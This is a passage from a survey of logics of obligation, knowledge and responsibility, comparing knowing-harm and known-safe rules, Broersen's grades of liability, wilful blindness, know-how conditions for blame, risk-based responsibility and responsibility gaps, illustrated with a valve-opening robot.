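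Pacuit and colleagues therefore add justified belief. They arrange the histories in nested *spheres*, with the most plausible ones in the innermost sphere. Agent i justifiably believes φ, written B_i φ, if φ is true in every history that fits the agent's observations within the smallest sphere containing any such history. The agent has a *default obligation* to do a if B_i G(a) is true. The histories that Uma finds plausible at first are those of patients without the allergy, and d is the better drug in all of them. Once Rebecca has spoken, none of these histories fits, so Uma's beliefs depend on a larger sphere, where d′ is better. She never had an absolute duty to give d, because she could not rule out the rarer histories in which it was the worse drug.

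Belief, unlike knowledge, can be false, so a default obligation can require something harmful. Until Rebecca speaks, Uma is fulfilling a default obligation. The valve robot would be in Uma's position if a normally reliable sensor reported an empty tunnel while the worker was inside. K_r cannot represent this excuse, because the robot does not *know* that the tunnel is empty.

Default obligations can also disappear when there are many witnesses. Pacuit and colleagues discuss the 1964 murder of Kitty Genovese in New York, using an account in which at least 38 people saw or heard part of the attack and about 35 minutes passed before anyone called the police. In every good history somebody calls, but each neighbour could think that somebody else would call. So no neighbour had a default obligation to call, although the neighbours as a group had a duty to act.

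Grossi, Kooi and colleagues (2021), in *How Knowledge Triggers Obligation*, model duties that new information can remove without using plausibility. They rank states from better to worse and write ⊙_i(φ|ψ) for a conditional duty. It is true if φ holds in all the best of the ψ-states that agent i cannot distinguish from the actual one. In their version of Uma's story, the best states are those in which Sam is well, followed by those in which he is ill and gets treatment. Uma has the conditional duty from the start: if Sam is ill, he ought to get treatment. She has no unconditional duty yet, because Sam is well in the best states she cannot rule out. Ann's news eliminates those states, and the unconditional duty follows. Grossi and colleagues call this step *epistemic detachment*. With ⊤ for a condition that is always true, the law is

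(⊙_i(φ|ψ) ∧ K_i ψ) → ⊙_i(φ|⊤).

Only the best states matter in this logic, so learning that they are out of reach can cancel a duty. In another example, a president knows that a world war has begun but not whether her own country is involved. She ought to keep it out of the war. When she learns that her country has been invaded, that duty lapses and she ought to send the army.

Grossi and colleagues call a duty *safe* if it still holds whatever true information the agent learns. A duty to bring about φ is safe if φ is true in the actual state and, among the states the agent cannot rule out, every state at least as good as a φ-state is also a φ-state. The president's duty to protect her civilians is an example. The requirement that φ be true is awkward for judging violations, because nobody can breach a safe duty, and if the president fails to protect her civilians, her duty to do so was not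 safe.

This logic gives the same result as Pacuit and colleagues' logic for the valve robot after a skipped check. The best states include one in which the robot opens the valve into an empty tunnel, so the robot has no duty to wait.

### Two rules for the valve

These logics thus support a *knowing-harm rule* for the valve, under which a run is a violation if the robot opens the valve while knowing that this brings harm. A stricter *known-safe rule* makes it a violation to open the valve without knowing that this is harmless. Written in CTLK, in a form constructed for illustration, the rules are:

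- Knowing-harm: AG(K_r AX(opened → harm) → AX ¬opened)
- Known-safe: AG(¬K_r AX(opened → ¬harm) → AX ¬opened)

When judging a finished run, AG and the last AX are read along that run only, as with the outcome rule. The part under K_r still covers every state the robot cannot distinguish from the current one, and every path from those states. Neither rule needs the condition that the robot has the option of opening the valve. Where it lacks that option, AX ¬opened is true, so the rule holds whatever the robot knows.

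The robot opens the valve in four of the eight runs. In the other four it waits, and those runs violate none of the rules.

| Run | Robot's local state | Harm | Outcome rule | Knowing-harm rule | Known-safe rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | seen in | yes | violation | violation | violation |
| 3 | not looked | yes | violation | no violation | violation |
| 5 | seen out | no | no violation | no violation | no violation |
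| 7 | not looked | no | no violation | no violation | violation |

One run breaks the knowing-harm rule, and three runs, including runs 3 and 7, break the known-safe rule. Run 7 is harmless and breaks only the known-safe rule.

The verdicts nest in this way in other models too, because an agent can know only what is true (knowledge is factive). If the robot violates the knowing-harm rule, it opens the valve knowing that this brings harm, so harm follows. Whenever opening the valve brings harm, the robot cannot have known that opening it was harmless, so it violates the known-safe rule.

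### Broersen's grades of duty

In the logic of Pacuit and colleagues, ignorance prevents a duty from arising. Broersen lets the duty stand and uses knowledge to determine which acts breach it. His logic is a *stit* logic, short for "seeing to it that". Four pieces of notation are enough to follow his definitions:

- [a xstit]φ means that agent a's present choice guarantees φ in the next state, whatever other agents do.
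- □φ means that φ is settled, because it is true on every history that passes through the present state.
- K_a φ means that a knows φ. Here knowledge can also concern the choice that a is making right now.
- V means that a violation has occurred.

The formula K_a[a xstit]φ then means that a *knowingly* sees to it that φ. In CTLK the robot's local state does not include the move it is about to make, so the two rules above instead use a conditional, "if the valve is open at the next step".

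Broersen defines five kinds of duty to see to it that φ. The last column of the table shows how each applies to the robot's second move if φ is "no harm" and the robot knows which move it is making.

| Duty | Broersen's label | Definition | The agent commits a violation if it ... | Runs in violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O | strict liability | □(¬[a xstit]φ → [a xstit]V) | does not guarantee φ | 1, 3 |
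| O′ | strict liability (weaker) | □([a xstit]¬φ → [a xstit]V) | guarantees that φ fails | 1, 3 |
| OK | recklessly | □(¬K_a[a xstit]φ → [a xstit]V) | does not knowingly guarantee φ | 1, 3, 7 |
| OK′ | knowingly recklessly | □(K_a¬[a xstit]φ → [a xstit]V) | knows that it does not guarantee φ | 1 |
| OK″ | knowingly | □(K_a[a xstit]¬φ → [a xstit]V) | knowingly guarantees that φ fails | 1 |

OK corresponds to the known-safe rule and OK″ to the knowing-harm rule. Broersen found the grade OK′ while writing the definitions, and it has no name on the legal scale. He has no separate operator for negligence, which he treats as a form of strict liability.

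Some of the grades coincide in the valve example only because the outcome of each move is certain. Suppose opening the valve onto a worker injured them only sometimes. A robot that saw the worker and opened the valve would know that it was not guaranteeing safety, but it would not be guaranteeing an injury either. It would breach OK′ but not OK″. It would also breach O even if the worker escaped unhurt, so O is stricter than the outcome rule. Broersen intends this, since an agent with such a duty does not escape liability because others happened to prevent the bad result.

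The definitions stand in a fixed order of strength, where a duty is stronger if more acts breach it:

- OK implies O. By factivity, an agent that knowingly guarantees φ does guarantee it. An agent that does not guarantee φ therefore does not knowingly guarantee it, and every breach of O is a breach of OK.
- O implies OK′. By factivity again, an agent that knows it does not guarantee φ really does not guarantee it.
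- OK′ implies OK″. No choice can guarantee both φ and ¬φ, so an agent that knowingly guarantees ¬φ also knows that it does not guarantee φ.

By the same steps O implies O′, and O′ implies OK″. Between O′ and OK′ there is no implication in either direction.

This order conflicts with Broersen's informal account, in which strict liability has the highest "deontic strength" because it allows the fewest excuses. His definitions make the duty not to act recklessly at least as strong as strict liability, and stronger in the valve example, where run 7 breaches OK but not O. Broersen does mention that OK implies O, but he does so in answer to a puzzle by Lennart Åqvist and does not relate it to his ranking. The puzzle arises in logics where obligation applies to facts. In those logics, if a guard ought to know that a robbery is happening, it follows that a robbery ought to happen. Broersen's obligations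 apply only to acts, and he finds it desirable that a duty to do something knowingly implies a duty to do it.

The conflict arises because OK can be breached without any harm. In law, a person is guilty of recklessly causing an injury only if they caused an injury. But adding this requirement to OK makes it too weak. An agent that does not guarantee safety cannot know that it does, so adding "and does not know that it does" to "does not guarantee safety" excludes no acts. Recklessness would then be equivalent to strict liability, with runs 1 and 3 as the violations.

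Justified belief can separate recklessness from strict liability. In a variant constructed for illustration, an act is reckless if it does not guarantee safety and the agent does not justifiably believe that it does. A robot that relied on a good sensor, opened the valve and injured a worker because the sensor had failed would then be strictly liable but not reckless. Strict liability would again be the stronger duty, as in Broersen's informal ranking.

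### Whether an ignorant agent has acted at all

Broersen raises the prior question of whether someone who does not know what they are doing has committed an *actus reus*. In his example, a train passenger unknowingly carries a deadly contagious disease, sits down next to someone and infects them. The passenger could have sat elsewhere, unlike the man in another of Broersen's examples, who is thrown off a high building and kills the person he lands on. Broersen nevertheless says that the passenger has not committed an *actus reus*, because the passenger did not spread the disease voluntarily. He proposes that to act voluntarily, an agent must knowingly bring about the result, and must either know that the result was not already settled or at least not know that it was.

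This proposal is hard to combine with strict liability, because if every guilty act required knowledge of what one was doing, nobody could be liable without that knowledge. Broersen leaves the condition out of his five definitions. The *Model Penal Code*'s list of involuntary movements, which he quotes, includes reflexes, movements during sleep and conduct under hypnosis, but not ignorance. By that standard the passenger sat down voluntarily, and the excuse concerns the guilty mind. The passenger is not guilty under the knowing-harm rule, with or without this proposal. Under the known-safe rule, the passenger is guilty, and so is every healthy traveller who boards a train without being certain that they carry no disease.

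### Not knowing the law

In each of Broersen's five definitions, the knowledge in question is about φ, and the agent commits the violation V whether or not it knows that it does. The definitions may therefore excuse a driver who did not see a child, but not one who did not know there was a speed limit. This matches the usual legal principle that ignorance of the law is no defence. Under section 2.02(9) of the *Model Penal Code*, the prosecution need not show that the accused knew their conduct was an offence, unless the Code or the definition of the offence requires it.

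For legal systems that do accept the excuse, Broersen adds a knowledge operator on the right of the arrow. The "knowingly" duty becomes

KOK″[a xstit]φ = □(K_a[a xstit]¬φ → K_a[a xstit]V).

This duty exists only if an agent that knowingly brought about the opposite of φ would also know that it was committing a violation. Suppose opening valves onto people is banned in some tunnels, and the robot does not know whether it is banned in this one. In run 1 the robot knows that it is injuring the worker but not that it is committing a violation. If the ban does apply, the robot has breached OK″, but it had no duty of the form KOK″.

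Uma cannot have this second excuse, because Pacuit and colleagues assign one set of values to the histories and all the agents reason with it. She may be unsure whether Sam is ill, but she cannot be unsure whether a sick neighbour ought to get treatment.

Areces, Cassano and colleagues (2023), in *A Deontic Logic of Knowingly Complying*, model an agent's grasp of the rules through the plans it cannot tell apart. Their example is a fire in a building. The evacuation procedure permits pulling the alarm, leaving by the stairs or a ramp, and calling the fire brigade. It forbids the lift. One agent has taken a safety course and regards the stairs and the ramp as equivalent but the lift as different. Another agent regards all three as equally good ways out. In this logic, an agent *knowingly complies* with a goal if there is a set of plans, indistinguishable to the agent, with three properties:

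- All the plans in the set are lawful.
- The agent can carry each of them through from every situation in which the starting condition holds.
- Each of them leads only to situations in which the goal is achieved.

The trained agent meets this standard with the set {stairs, ramp}. The untrained agent does not, because its only set includes the lift. If it happens to take the stairs, it complies by luck, much as the robot avoids harm by luck in run 7.

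Areces and colleagues keep the language small so that reasoning in it stays manageable. Deciding whether a formula can be true in some model is NP-complete, which is no harder than for ordinary propositional logic, whereas for some stit logics no algorithm can decide this. One drawback is that the operator describes the plans available to an agent, not the plan it carries out. A formula of this kind is true everywhere in a model or nowhere, so it cannot by itself distinguish a run in which the agent is guilty from one in which it is innocent.

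### Choosing not to look

A robot that never reads its sensor never breaks the knowing-harm rule, provided the tunnel is sometimes empty. The design "skip, then open" complies with the rule even though it injures every worker in the tunnel when the valve opens. Uma could likewise avoid new duties by not answering the door. Pacuit and colleagues do not extend their excuse to a hospital, which has to keep itself informed about its patients, but that duty to know needs a different rule.

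Criminal law deals with people who avoid finding out through the doctrine of *wilful blindness*. In *Global Tech Appliances*, a 2011 patent case, the US Supreme Court required that the defendant believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. The Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011) describes this as the first time the Court had accepted wilful blindness in place of actual knowledge, and predicts that the standard will also affect federal criminal cases. Recklessness requires less, according to a passage of the judgment reproduced in Childs's *Willful Blindness* (2024).

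Justice Kennedy dissented. The Heritage Foundation's *The Supreme Court's Willful Blindness Doctrine Opens the Door to More Wrongful Criminal Convictions* reports his objection that wilful blindness is not the same as knowledge. His distinction also holds in epistemic logic. After a skipped check, K_r in is false as long as the tunnel is empty in one run, however likely the worker is to be inside. A court that convicts the wilfully blind treats them as if they had known, and has to justify this by arguing that they are just as much to blame.

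American states have differed on whether awareness of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowledge of it. A clause in the *Model Penal Code* says that it does, even if the person did not avoid finding out. Delaware has the same clause, as Justia's *Knowledge of high probability* (2025) shows. Missouri's legislature adopted the Code's definition of "knowingly" but left the clause out, and a court there concluded that such awareness proved only recklessness, according to Lexplug's *State v. Nations*.

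In the valve example, wilful blindness would cover only some cases of not looking. If the tunnel is nearly always occupied and the robot has that information, opening the valve after deliberately avoiding the check meets both of the Supreme Court's requirements. If the tunnel is occupied one time in ten, the probability is not high, and run 3 is at most reckless, even though the check took little effort and would have prevented the injury.

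CTLK can express part of the doctrine. At time 0 the robot knows that it could find out where the worker is, since K_r EX(K_r in ∨ K_r ¬in) is true. In run 3 it skips the check and then opens the valve. But CTLK cannot express that the robot skipped the check *in order to* stay ignorant rather than to save time. That would require an operator for intention, such as the one in the stit logic of *A Logic-Based Analysis of Responsibility* (2023).

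Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, measures how easy it would have been to find out. He is concerned with companies that could learn a fact by searching their own data. Each available check gets a score,

s = (1 − ε) / (1 + T/τ),

where T is its expected cost, τ is a reference cost that depends on the context, and ε is its error rate. Suppose that τ is ten seconds. The valve robot's perfect sensor, if a reading takes one second, scores 1/1.1, or about 0.91. An equally accurate inspection that takes an hour scores about 0.003. Perrier suggests that deliberately suppressing a check with a very high score could be evidence of wilful blindness. The score helps to rule out the excuse that checking was impractical. Whether the company avoided the check deliberately is a separate question, which has to be settled from other evidence.

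The known-safe rule closes the gap without relying on motives or probabilities. The robot gains nothing by skipping the check, because it may not open the valve without the information. But the rule makes no exception for an agent that has no way of finding out. If the sensor is broken and nothing else can show whether the tunnel is empty, the robot has not avoided any information and so is not wilfully blind. It must still leave the valve shut until the sensor works again, even if a worker enters the tunnel only once in ten years.

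## The view that the agent must have known how to prevent the harm or lower its risk

The known-safe rule can blame an agent for harm even when the agent had no option it knew to be harmless. The valve robot always has such an option, because it can wait. Someone who must open a safe to prevent some harm, but doesn't know the password, has none, because any password they try may be wrong and doing nothing doesn't help. A family of logics excuses this person by holding an agent responsible for harm only if it knew how to prevent it.

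### Knowing that a way out exists and knowing which it is

The safe comes from Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning About Responsibility for Taking Risks*. Anyone standing in front of it knows that some password opens it, but this does not tell them which one. Suppose there are only two candidates, 1 and 2, and write [a]φ for "however action a turns out, φ is true afterwards". Two formulas then express different kinds of knowledge:

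- K_i([enter 1]open ∨ [enter 2]open): agent i knows that one of the passwords works.
- K_i[enter 1]open ∨ K_i[enter 2]open: there is a password that i knows to work.

Suppose an agent doesn't know whether the password is 1 or 2. The agent knows that one of them works, but doesn't know which, because neither works in both of the states the agent considers possible. With more actions, the contrast is between knowing that some action works, K_i ∃a [a]φ, and knowing of a particular action that it works, ∃a K_i[a]φ, where ∃a ("for some action a") abbreviates a long "or".

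A strategy prescribes an action for every state, and it is *uniform* if it prescribes the same action in all states that the agent cannot distinguish. "Enter the right password" is not uniform, because it prescribes entering 1 in one state and 2 in another, and only an agent that could tell those states apart could follow it. Yazdanpanah, Dastani and colleagues (2019), in *Strategic Responsibility Under Imperfect Information*, hold that a realistic model of ability should admit only uniform strategies.

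An agent can have a uniform strategy that works without knowing how to achieve the outcome. "Enter 1" is a uniform strategy, and it opens the safe if the password happens to be 1. To know how to open the safe, the agent must have a uniform strategy that succeeds from every state it cannot distinguish from the actual one. Yazdanpanah and colleagues intend something like this, since they say that a responsible group must have been able to avoid the outcome given its knowledge. But their formal definition considers only the paths that start from the actual state so, taken literally, it implies that a person would be to blame for failing to guess the password.

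Naumov and Tao (2018), in *Knowledge and Blameworthiness*, adopt the stronger requirement that the agent knew how to prevent the harm. In their logic, B_C φ, which means that a group C is blameable for φ, is true if φ is true and C had a joint action that would have prevented φ in every initial state that C could not distinguish from the actual one. In their example, a truck with failed brakes approaches an intersection. The driver of a car can avoid it either by slowing down or by accelerating, depending on the truck's exact speed, which she does not know. She slows down, and they collide. Although one of her actions would have prevented the collision, she is not blameable, because she did not know which one. A self-driving car that had received the truck's speed by radio would be blameable. Naumov and Tao regard the driver's case as one of strict liability. Their definition does not require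 C to know that φ happened, so a murderer who never learns that the victim died is still blameable for the death.

### Groups, causes and abilities

Often no single agent could have prevented the harm. Yazdanpanah and colleagues give the example of four community leaders who visit a king. N and E carry pills with 1 and 3 grams of poison. W and S carry pills with 3 and 5 grams of theriacal, which neutralises the poison gram for gram. A surplus of 4 grams of either substance kills. N and E have access to the king's wine first, then W and S, and none of them knows what the others do. All four drop in their pills, which leaves a surplus of 4 grams of theriacal, and the king dies.

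A group is *backward responsible* for an outcome if, at some moment in the history, it had a uniform strategy to avoid the outcome and no smaller group within it had one. No single leader meets this definition, but W and S together do, because if W drops his pill and S keeps his, the surplus is at most 3 grams whatever N and E do. The other responsible groups are N with S, E with S, and N, E and W together. Yazdanpanah and colleagues divide responsibility among individuals using the Shapley value, a game-theoretic measure of each member's average contribution to the groups it might join. S receives half and the others a sixth each. The researchers suggest that a legal system could split a penalty in the same way.

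*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* distinguishes responsibility based on ability from responsibility based on causation. Its causal backward responsibility, described earlier, holds the other players' behaviour fixed, as if the group could foresee it. A group has *strategic* backward responsibility if, at some point in the play, it had a strategy that would have avoided the outcome whatever the other players did, from every state it could not distinguish from the actual one. Again, no smaller group within it may meet the condition.

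Suppose two players independently choose heads or tails, and the bad outcome is a mismatch. After a mismatch, each player is causally responsible, because each could have prevented it by choosing the other side. Neither is strategically responsible alone, since neither knew which side to choose, but the pair is strategically responsible, because the two could have agreed on a side. If a coin toss replaces one player's choice and the other player sees the result before choosing, that player alone is strategically responsible for a mismatch.

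The equivalence between forward responsibility and backward responsibility on all plays, mentioned earlier, holds for the strategic kind. It requires agents to have perfect recall and group members to share what they know. Otherwise a group might have a successful plan for each of two situations but no plan that works in both, because the member who has to act cannot tell them apart.

Whether an agent caused an outcome is independent of whether the agent could have prevented it. Karimian, Khan and Lespérance (2026), in *Causal, Strategic, and Combined Responsibility Attribution in Situation Calculus Concurrent Game Structures*, prove this with an example of an attempted murder. Two killers each put half a lethal dose into a drink, a waiter serves it, and a guard does nothing. The waiter's act is a cause, but the waiter could not have prevented the attempt, because one of the killers would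 have served the drink instead. The guard could have prevented the attempt by stepping in, but did nothing that caused it. Only the two killers together both caused the attempt and could have prevented it.

The terminology in this field is inconsistent. Karimian and colleagues call the guard's responsibility "strategic", but their definition holds the other agents' behaviour fixed, which is what *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* calls causal. They also assume that every agent can see the full state of the game, so in their logic, not knowing that the drink was poisoned would not excuse the guard.

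### The basic formula and the valve

To express responsibility after the fact, Gladyshev and colleagues use an operator Y, for "yesterday". Yφ is true at a state if φ was true one step earlier. Each state in their models has at most one predecessor, so histories can branch towards the future but not towards the past. For a single agent i, the formula for responsibility is

Resp_i(φ) = φ ∧ Y ∃a K_i[a]¬φ.

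It is true if φ holds now and, one step ago, there was an action that i knew would prevent φ. The action must have been available to i at the time, because otherwise [a]¬φ could be vacuously true, like the earlier implications about opening the valve at time 0.

For a group G, the definition treats a as a joint action, replaces K_i with "everybody in G knows", and adds a clause that excludes groups with unnecessary members. Gladyshev and colleagues think *distributed knowledge*, what the members would know if they pooled their information, is too weak a basis for blame. They think *common knowledge*, where everybody also knows that everybody knows, and so on without end, is too strong. Naumov and Tao use distributed knowledge, so in their logic two people who each have half of a safe's password together know how to open the safe.

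In the valve example, the robot that did not look is responsible under the formula. In run 3 there is harm at time 2. One step earlier, the robot was in the local state "not looked" and did not know whether the tunnel was occupied or empty. Waiting is harmless either way, so K_r[wait]¬harm was true at that step, and Resp_r(harm) is true at time 2. Resp_r(harm) is also true at time 2 in run 1. No other run contains harm, so the formula gives the same results as the outcome rule.

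An agent can therefore meet the know-how condition without knowing of the danger. In run 3 the robot did not know that opening the valve would hurt anyone, but it did not need to know this to know that waiting was safe. Unlike the knowing-harm rule, which concerns what an agent knows about the act it performs, the know-how condition concerns the acts it could have performed instead. An agent with a default that it knows is safe always meets the condition.

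The condition makes a difference only when the default is dangerous as well. In a variant constructed for illustration, the pipe will burst and injure the worker unless the robot releases the pressure into one of two tunnels, and the worker is in one of them. After skipping the check, the robot knows that one of the two valves is safe to open but not which one. If the worker gets hurt, Resp_r(harm) is false. The robot could have looked first, though, and a formula that goes back two steps takes this into account:

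harm ∧ YY ∃a K_r[a] ∃b K_r[b]¬harm.

Two steps ago, the robot had an available action a, and it knew that after a it would know which action b would prevent harm. Here a is the check and b is opening the valve to the empty tunnel. The formula is true, so the robot is responsible after all.

Gladyshev and colleagues point out that such nesting works for any fixed number of steps, but that their logic cannot express "at some time in the past". This limit affects even the original valve example. At time 3 in run 3 the worker is still injured, but Resp_r(harm) is false because the injury had already happened one step earlier and the robot could no longer prevent it. A judge who evaluates the run at time 3 has to choose the version with two Ys.

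### Responsibility for a risk

So far, an agent is responsible only for harm that occurred. Gladyshev and colleagues argue that this is too narrow, since the law also punishes people for endangering others, for example by driving recklessly or leaving a gun within a child's reach. They use two examples:

- A health-care advisor chooses a treatment for a patient who has a 60% risk of death without treatment. With treatments A, B and C the risk is 55%, 30% and 10%.
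- A self-driving car on a motorway can keep its speed, which leaves the risk of an accident at .001, speed up, which raises it to .005, or stop at a parking lot, which reduces it to 0.

The paper gives the car's risks as .001% and .005% when it introduces the example, but as .001 and .005 in the formal model, which are a hundred times higher. The figures here are from the model.

In these models an action can have several outcomes, and each resulting state carries the probabilities of all the outcomes that the last step could have had. Treatment A leads to a state where the patient lives and to one where the patient dies. The probability of death, Pr(death), is .55 in both, so the state of a patient who survives still records the risk the advisor took. Three further formulas use these probabilities. For a single agent, with r ranging over a fixed finite set of possible probabilities, they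 are:

- Exceeding a threshold α: Pr(φ) > α ∧ Y ∃a K_i[a]Pr(φ) ≤ α
- Not minimising the risk: ∃r (Pr(φ) ≥ r ∧ Y ∃a K_i[a]Pr(φ) < r)
- Increasing the risk: ∃r (Pr(φ) > r ∧ Y(Pr(φ) = r ∧ ∃a K_i[a]Pr(φ) ≤ r))

None of them requires φ to be true. The verdicts on the two examples are as follows, with the threshold set at .001:

| Choice | Risk | Basic formula | Exceeds threshold | Does not minimise risk | Increases risk |
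|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | .55 | no | no | yes | no |
| Treatment B | .3 | no | no | yes | no |
| Treatment C | .1 | no | no | no | no |
| Keep speed | .001 | only after an accident | no | yes | no |
| Speed up | .005 | only after an accident | yes | yes | yes |
| Stop | 0 | no | no | no | no |

Under the basic formula, the advisor is never to blame, because no treatment is certain to save the patient. The car is to blame for speeding up only if an accident follows, so blame depends on luck, as it does in runs 3 and 7.

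A threshold removes that dependence, but Gladyshev and colleagues object that laws against endangerment usually do not specify a number. Oddly, a stricter threshold can also clear an agent of responsibility, if no available action meets it. Suppose the advisor chooses A. With a threshold of 10%, the advisor is responsible, because C would have met it. Lowering the threshold to 5% acquits the advisor, because no treatment gets the risk that low.

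Requiring the lowest possible risk gives sensible results for the advisor, but it means that every car that does not pull over is at fault. Gladyshev and colleagues mention a version with a tolerance ε, which allows risks slightly above the minimum. With ε = .002, for example, the car may keep its speed but not speed up.

Under the formula for increasing the risk, the car may again keep its speed, but the advisor may also choose A, even though C would have cut the risk of death by a further 45 percentage points. The verdict depends on the baseline, which the treatment model represents awkwardly. Since probabilities in these models describe the step just taken, the 60% at the start is formally the chance that the patient is already dead by then. A model with "no treatment" as a fourth action, with a 60% risk of death, would be closer to the story.

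*An Axiomatic Approach to Formalized Responsibility Ascription* (2021) makes the requirement to minimise risk a matter of degree by subtracting the smallest achievable risk from the risk of the chosen action. In one example, an agent that ignores a danger it could have tested for scores 1, while an agent that tests scores 0. By the same subtraction, treatments A, B and C would score .45, .2 and 0. An agent's abilities can also affect its share of the responsibility. In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), two agents collide after following the same randomised strategy, which gave each some chance of not braking. The agent that could have avoided the collision entirely gets the larger share.

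Under the risk formulas, the robot is not responsible in run 7 of the eight-run model, where it opened the valve without looking and was lucky. The worker's position is already settled when the robot moves, so opening the valve has a risk of 1 in run 3 and 0 in run 7. The robot's uncertainty appears in K_r, but not in Pr. If the worker instead wanders about and is in the tunnel one time in ten when the valve opens, the risk is .1 whether or not anyone gets hurt, and the robot has failed to minimise it in both cases. Whether the lucky robot is responsible thus depends on whether the modeller treats the worker's position as fixed but unknown to the robot or as still subject to chance.

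Gladyshev and colleagues prove that their axioms for the logic are complete, which means that every formula true in all models follows from them. They also prove that an algorithm can decide whether a formula is true somewhere in some model, and that checking a formula in a given model takes time polynomial in the sizes of both. However, the quantifier ∃a is shorthand for an "or" over joint actions, so formulas grow quickly with the number of agents.

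Because the set of probabilities is finite, ∃r becomes another finite "or", and the logic can compare the risk in two states without a theory of real numbers. Gladyshev and colleagues defend the restriction by noting that leaflets for medicines also list side effects in a few bands, such as "fewer than 1 in 1000". The strategies of Yazdanpanah and colleagues can extend over any number of steps, which makes checking harder. Their checking problem is complete for Δ^P_2, the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time if it can repeatedly call a solver for NP problems.

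### Minimising the harm or one's own part in it

An agent that wants to avoid responsibility could try to lower the probability of the harm or the probability that its own act causes the harm. Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, shows that these aims can conflict. Two assassins each control a switch, and a bomb explodes if either switch is on. The second assassin thinks there is a 60% chance that the first will turn his switch on. The second turns on his own switch, which makes the explosion certain. The first leaves his off, and the bomb explodes.

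The second assassin raised the probability of the explosion from .6 to 1, and he is plainly responsible. Yet he minimised the probability of causing it. With his switch on, he causes the explosion only if the first switch is off, and the probability of that is .4. If he had left his switch off, he would have caused the explosion with probability .6, because one of the three detonators works only when the first switch is on and the second is off. Beckers concludes that the probability of the harm matters more than the probability of causing it.

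The probability of the harm is not enough by itself either. Suppose two snipers aim at the same victim, and each is certain that the other will shoot. For each sniper, the probability of the death is 1 whatever he does, so if only that probability counted, neither would be responsible. Beckers therefore adds a tie-breaker. An agent whose action caused the outcome is responsible if, by the agent's own probabilities, another action would have made the outcome less likely, or would have left it equally likely but made the agent less likely to cause it.

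The tie-breaker also settles the case of the robot that sees the worker and opens the valve just before the pipe is certain to burst. The robot could not have saved the worker, so it did not know how to prevent the injury. Under Beckers's definition it is still responsible, since waiting would have left the injury just as certain without making the robot its cause. Because the definition relies on the agent's own probabilities, it has a different loophole. A robot that carelessly assumes the tunnel is empty assigns a probability of 0 to harm whatever it does, so it is not responsible in run 3.

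### When nobody knew what to do

A serious objection to requiring know-how is that it can leave nobody responsible. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, discuss drawing straws. Alice hides which of two straws is short, and Bob picks one and loses. He could have won by picking the other straw, but he did not know which one would win, so under this requirement he is not responsible for losing. Alice is not responsible either, because she could not control which straw he picked. An outcome for which nobody is responsible belongs to a *responsibility gap*.

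Gaps are hard to prevent by design. For yes-or-no decisions in which everyone can see what has happened so far, Naumov and Tao prove that there is no gap exactly if every possible course of events includes a moment when one agent can force either result. They call this arrangement an *elected dictatorship*. If information is incomplete, it is enough that the agent at such a moment also knows how to force each result. The agent must at least be able to force each result and know how to force one of them, and the exact condition lies between these two. Bob does not meet the weaker condition, because he can force either result but does not know how to force either.

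One reply is to hold someone responsible for the gap itself. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) gives an example in which 15 kilograms of a pollutant are enough to kill the fish in a river, and factories A and B have 20 kilograms each. A decides first, and B sees what A does. If A dumps its pollutant, nobody is responsible for the dead fish, because B can no longer save them and A could not have guaranteed that B would hold back. But if A had held back, B would have been responsible for any deaths. A is therefore responsible for the fact that nobody is responsible for the deaths, which is *second-order* responsibility.

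Jiang and Naumov prove that if n agents each act once, in sequence, somebody is always responsible at some order up to n. They prefer this to blaming the smallest group that could have prevented the harm, because the members of a group can blame one another. But their result does not help with the straws, because it assumes that each agent knows all the earlier choices.

Another reply is that someone else may have had the missing knowledge. In *Duty to Warn in Strategic Games*, Naumov and Tao (2019) discuss Tatiana Tarasoff, whom Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, killed in 1969. Her parents could have taken her away at the right time, but they did not know when that was. Poddar had told a psychiatrist at the university's clinic that he intended to kill her, and Naumov and Tao assume that the university could estimate when he would attack. They write B_C^D φ for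 "φ is true and C knew how D could have prevented φ". This formula holds when φ is Tarasoff's death, C is the university and D is her parents. The parents are not blameable, because they did not know how to prevent her death.

The same formula fills the gap in the straw example by making Alice blameable, because she knew which straw Bob should have taken. It would be strange to blame her, though, since telling him would have defeated the purpose of drawing straws. The formula has no condition on whether C could have warned D, should have, or did. If the truck with the failed brakes counts as an agent that knows its own speed, the formula makes it blameable for the collision, even though it was broadcasting that speed to every car that could receive it.

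In 1976 the California Supreme Court ruled in the Tarasoff case that a therapist must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim of a dangerous patient, which may mean warning the victim or notifying the police. This duty covers more than the formula B_C^D φ, because it binds both therapists who determine that a patient is dangerous and those who, by the standards of their profession, should have.

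## The view that the agent should have known

The robot in run 3 did not know that the worker was in the tunnel, but it had a perfect sensor that it did not read. This is negligence in the ordinary sense, like that of a therapist who should have recognised a dangerous patient. The operator K_r alone cannot express this kind of negligence.

### Careless and innocent ignorance

In a variant made up for illustration, a second robot works on a tunnel with no sensor. Its first move is always "skip", so its model contains only runs 3, 4, 7 and 8. Workers enter this tunnel so rarely that nobody would expect the robot to leave the valve shut forever. If it opens the valve while a worker is inside, its ignorance is innocent, whereas the first robot's was careless.

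At time 1 both robots are in the local state "not looked", and K_r in is false for both. Every other CTLK formula also has the same truth value for the careless robot as for the innocent one, at time 1 and afterwards. This is because the operators of CTLK depend only on later states and on states with the same local state, and from "not looked" these are the same in both models. The robots differ only at time 0, where K_r EX(K_r in ∨ K_r ¬in) is true for the careless robot, which has a sensor, and false for the innocent one. An account of "should have known" therefore has to use something besides the agent's knowledge when it acts, such as a norm, a better-informed agent or an earlier moment.

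### Strict liability for what people can foresee

Broersen treats negligence as strict liability because what the agent knew makes no difference in either case. He finds negligence peculiar only in that people can argue about what a normal person foresees, and so about which results should carry strict liability. They have that argument before anyone writes a formula. Once a lawmaker has decided that a normal person can foresee injuries from opening valves, the duty not to injure anyone becomes Broersen's strict-liability duty, and run 3 breaches it.

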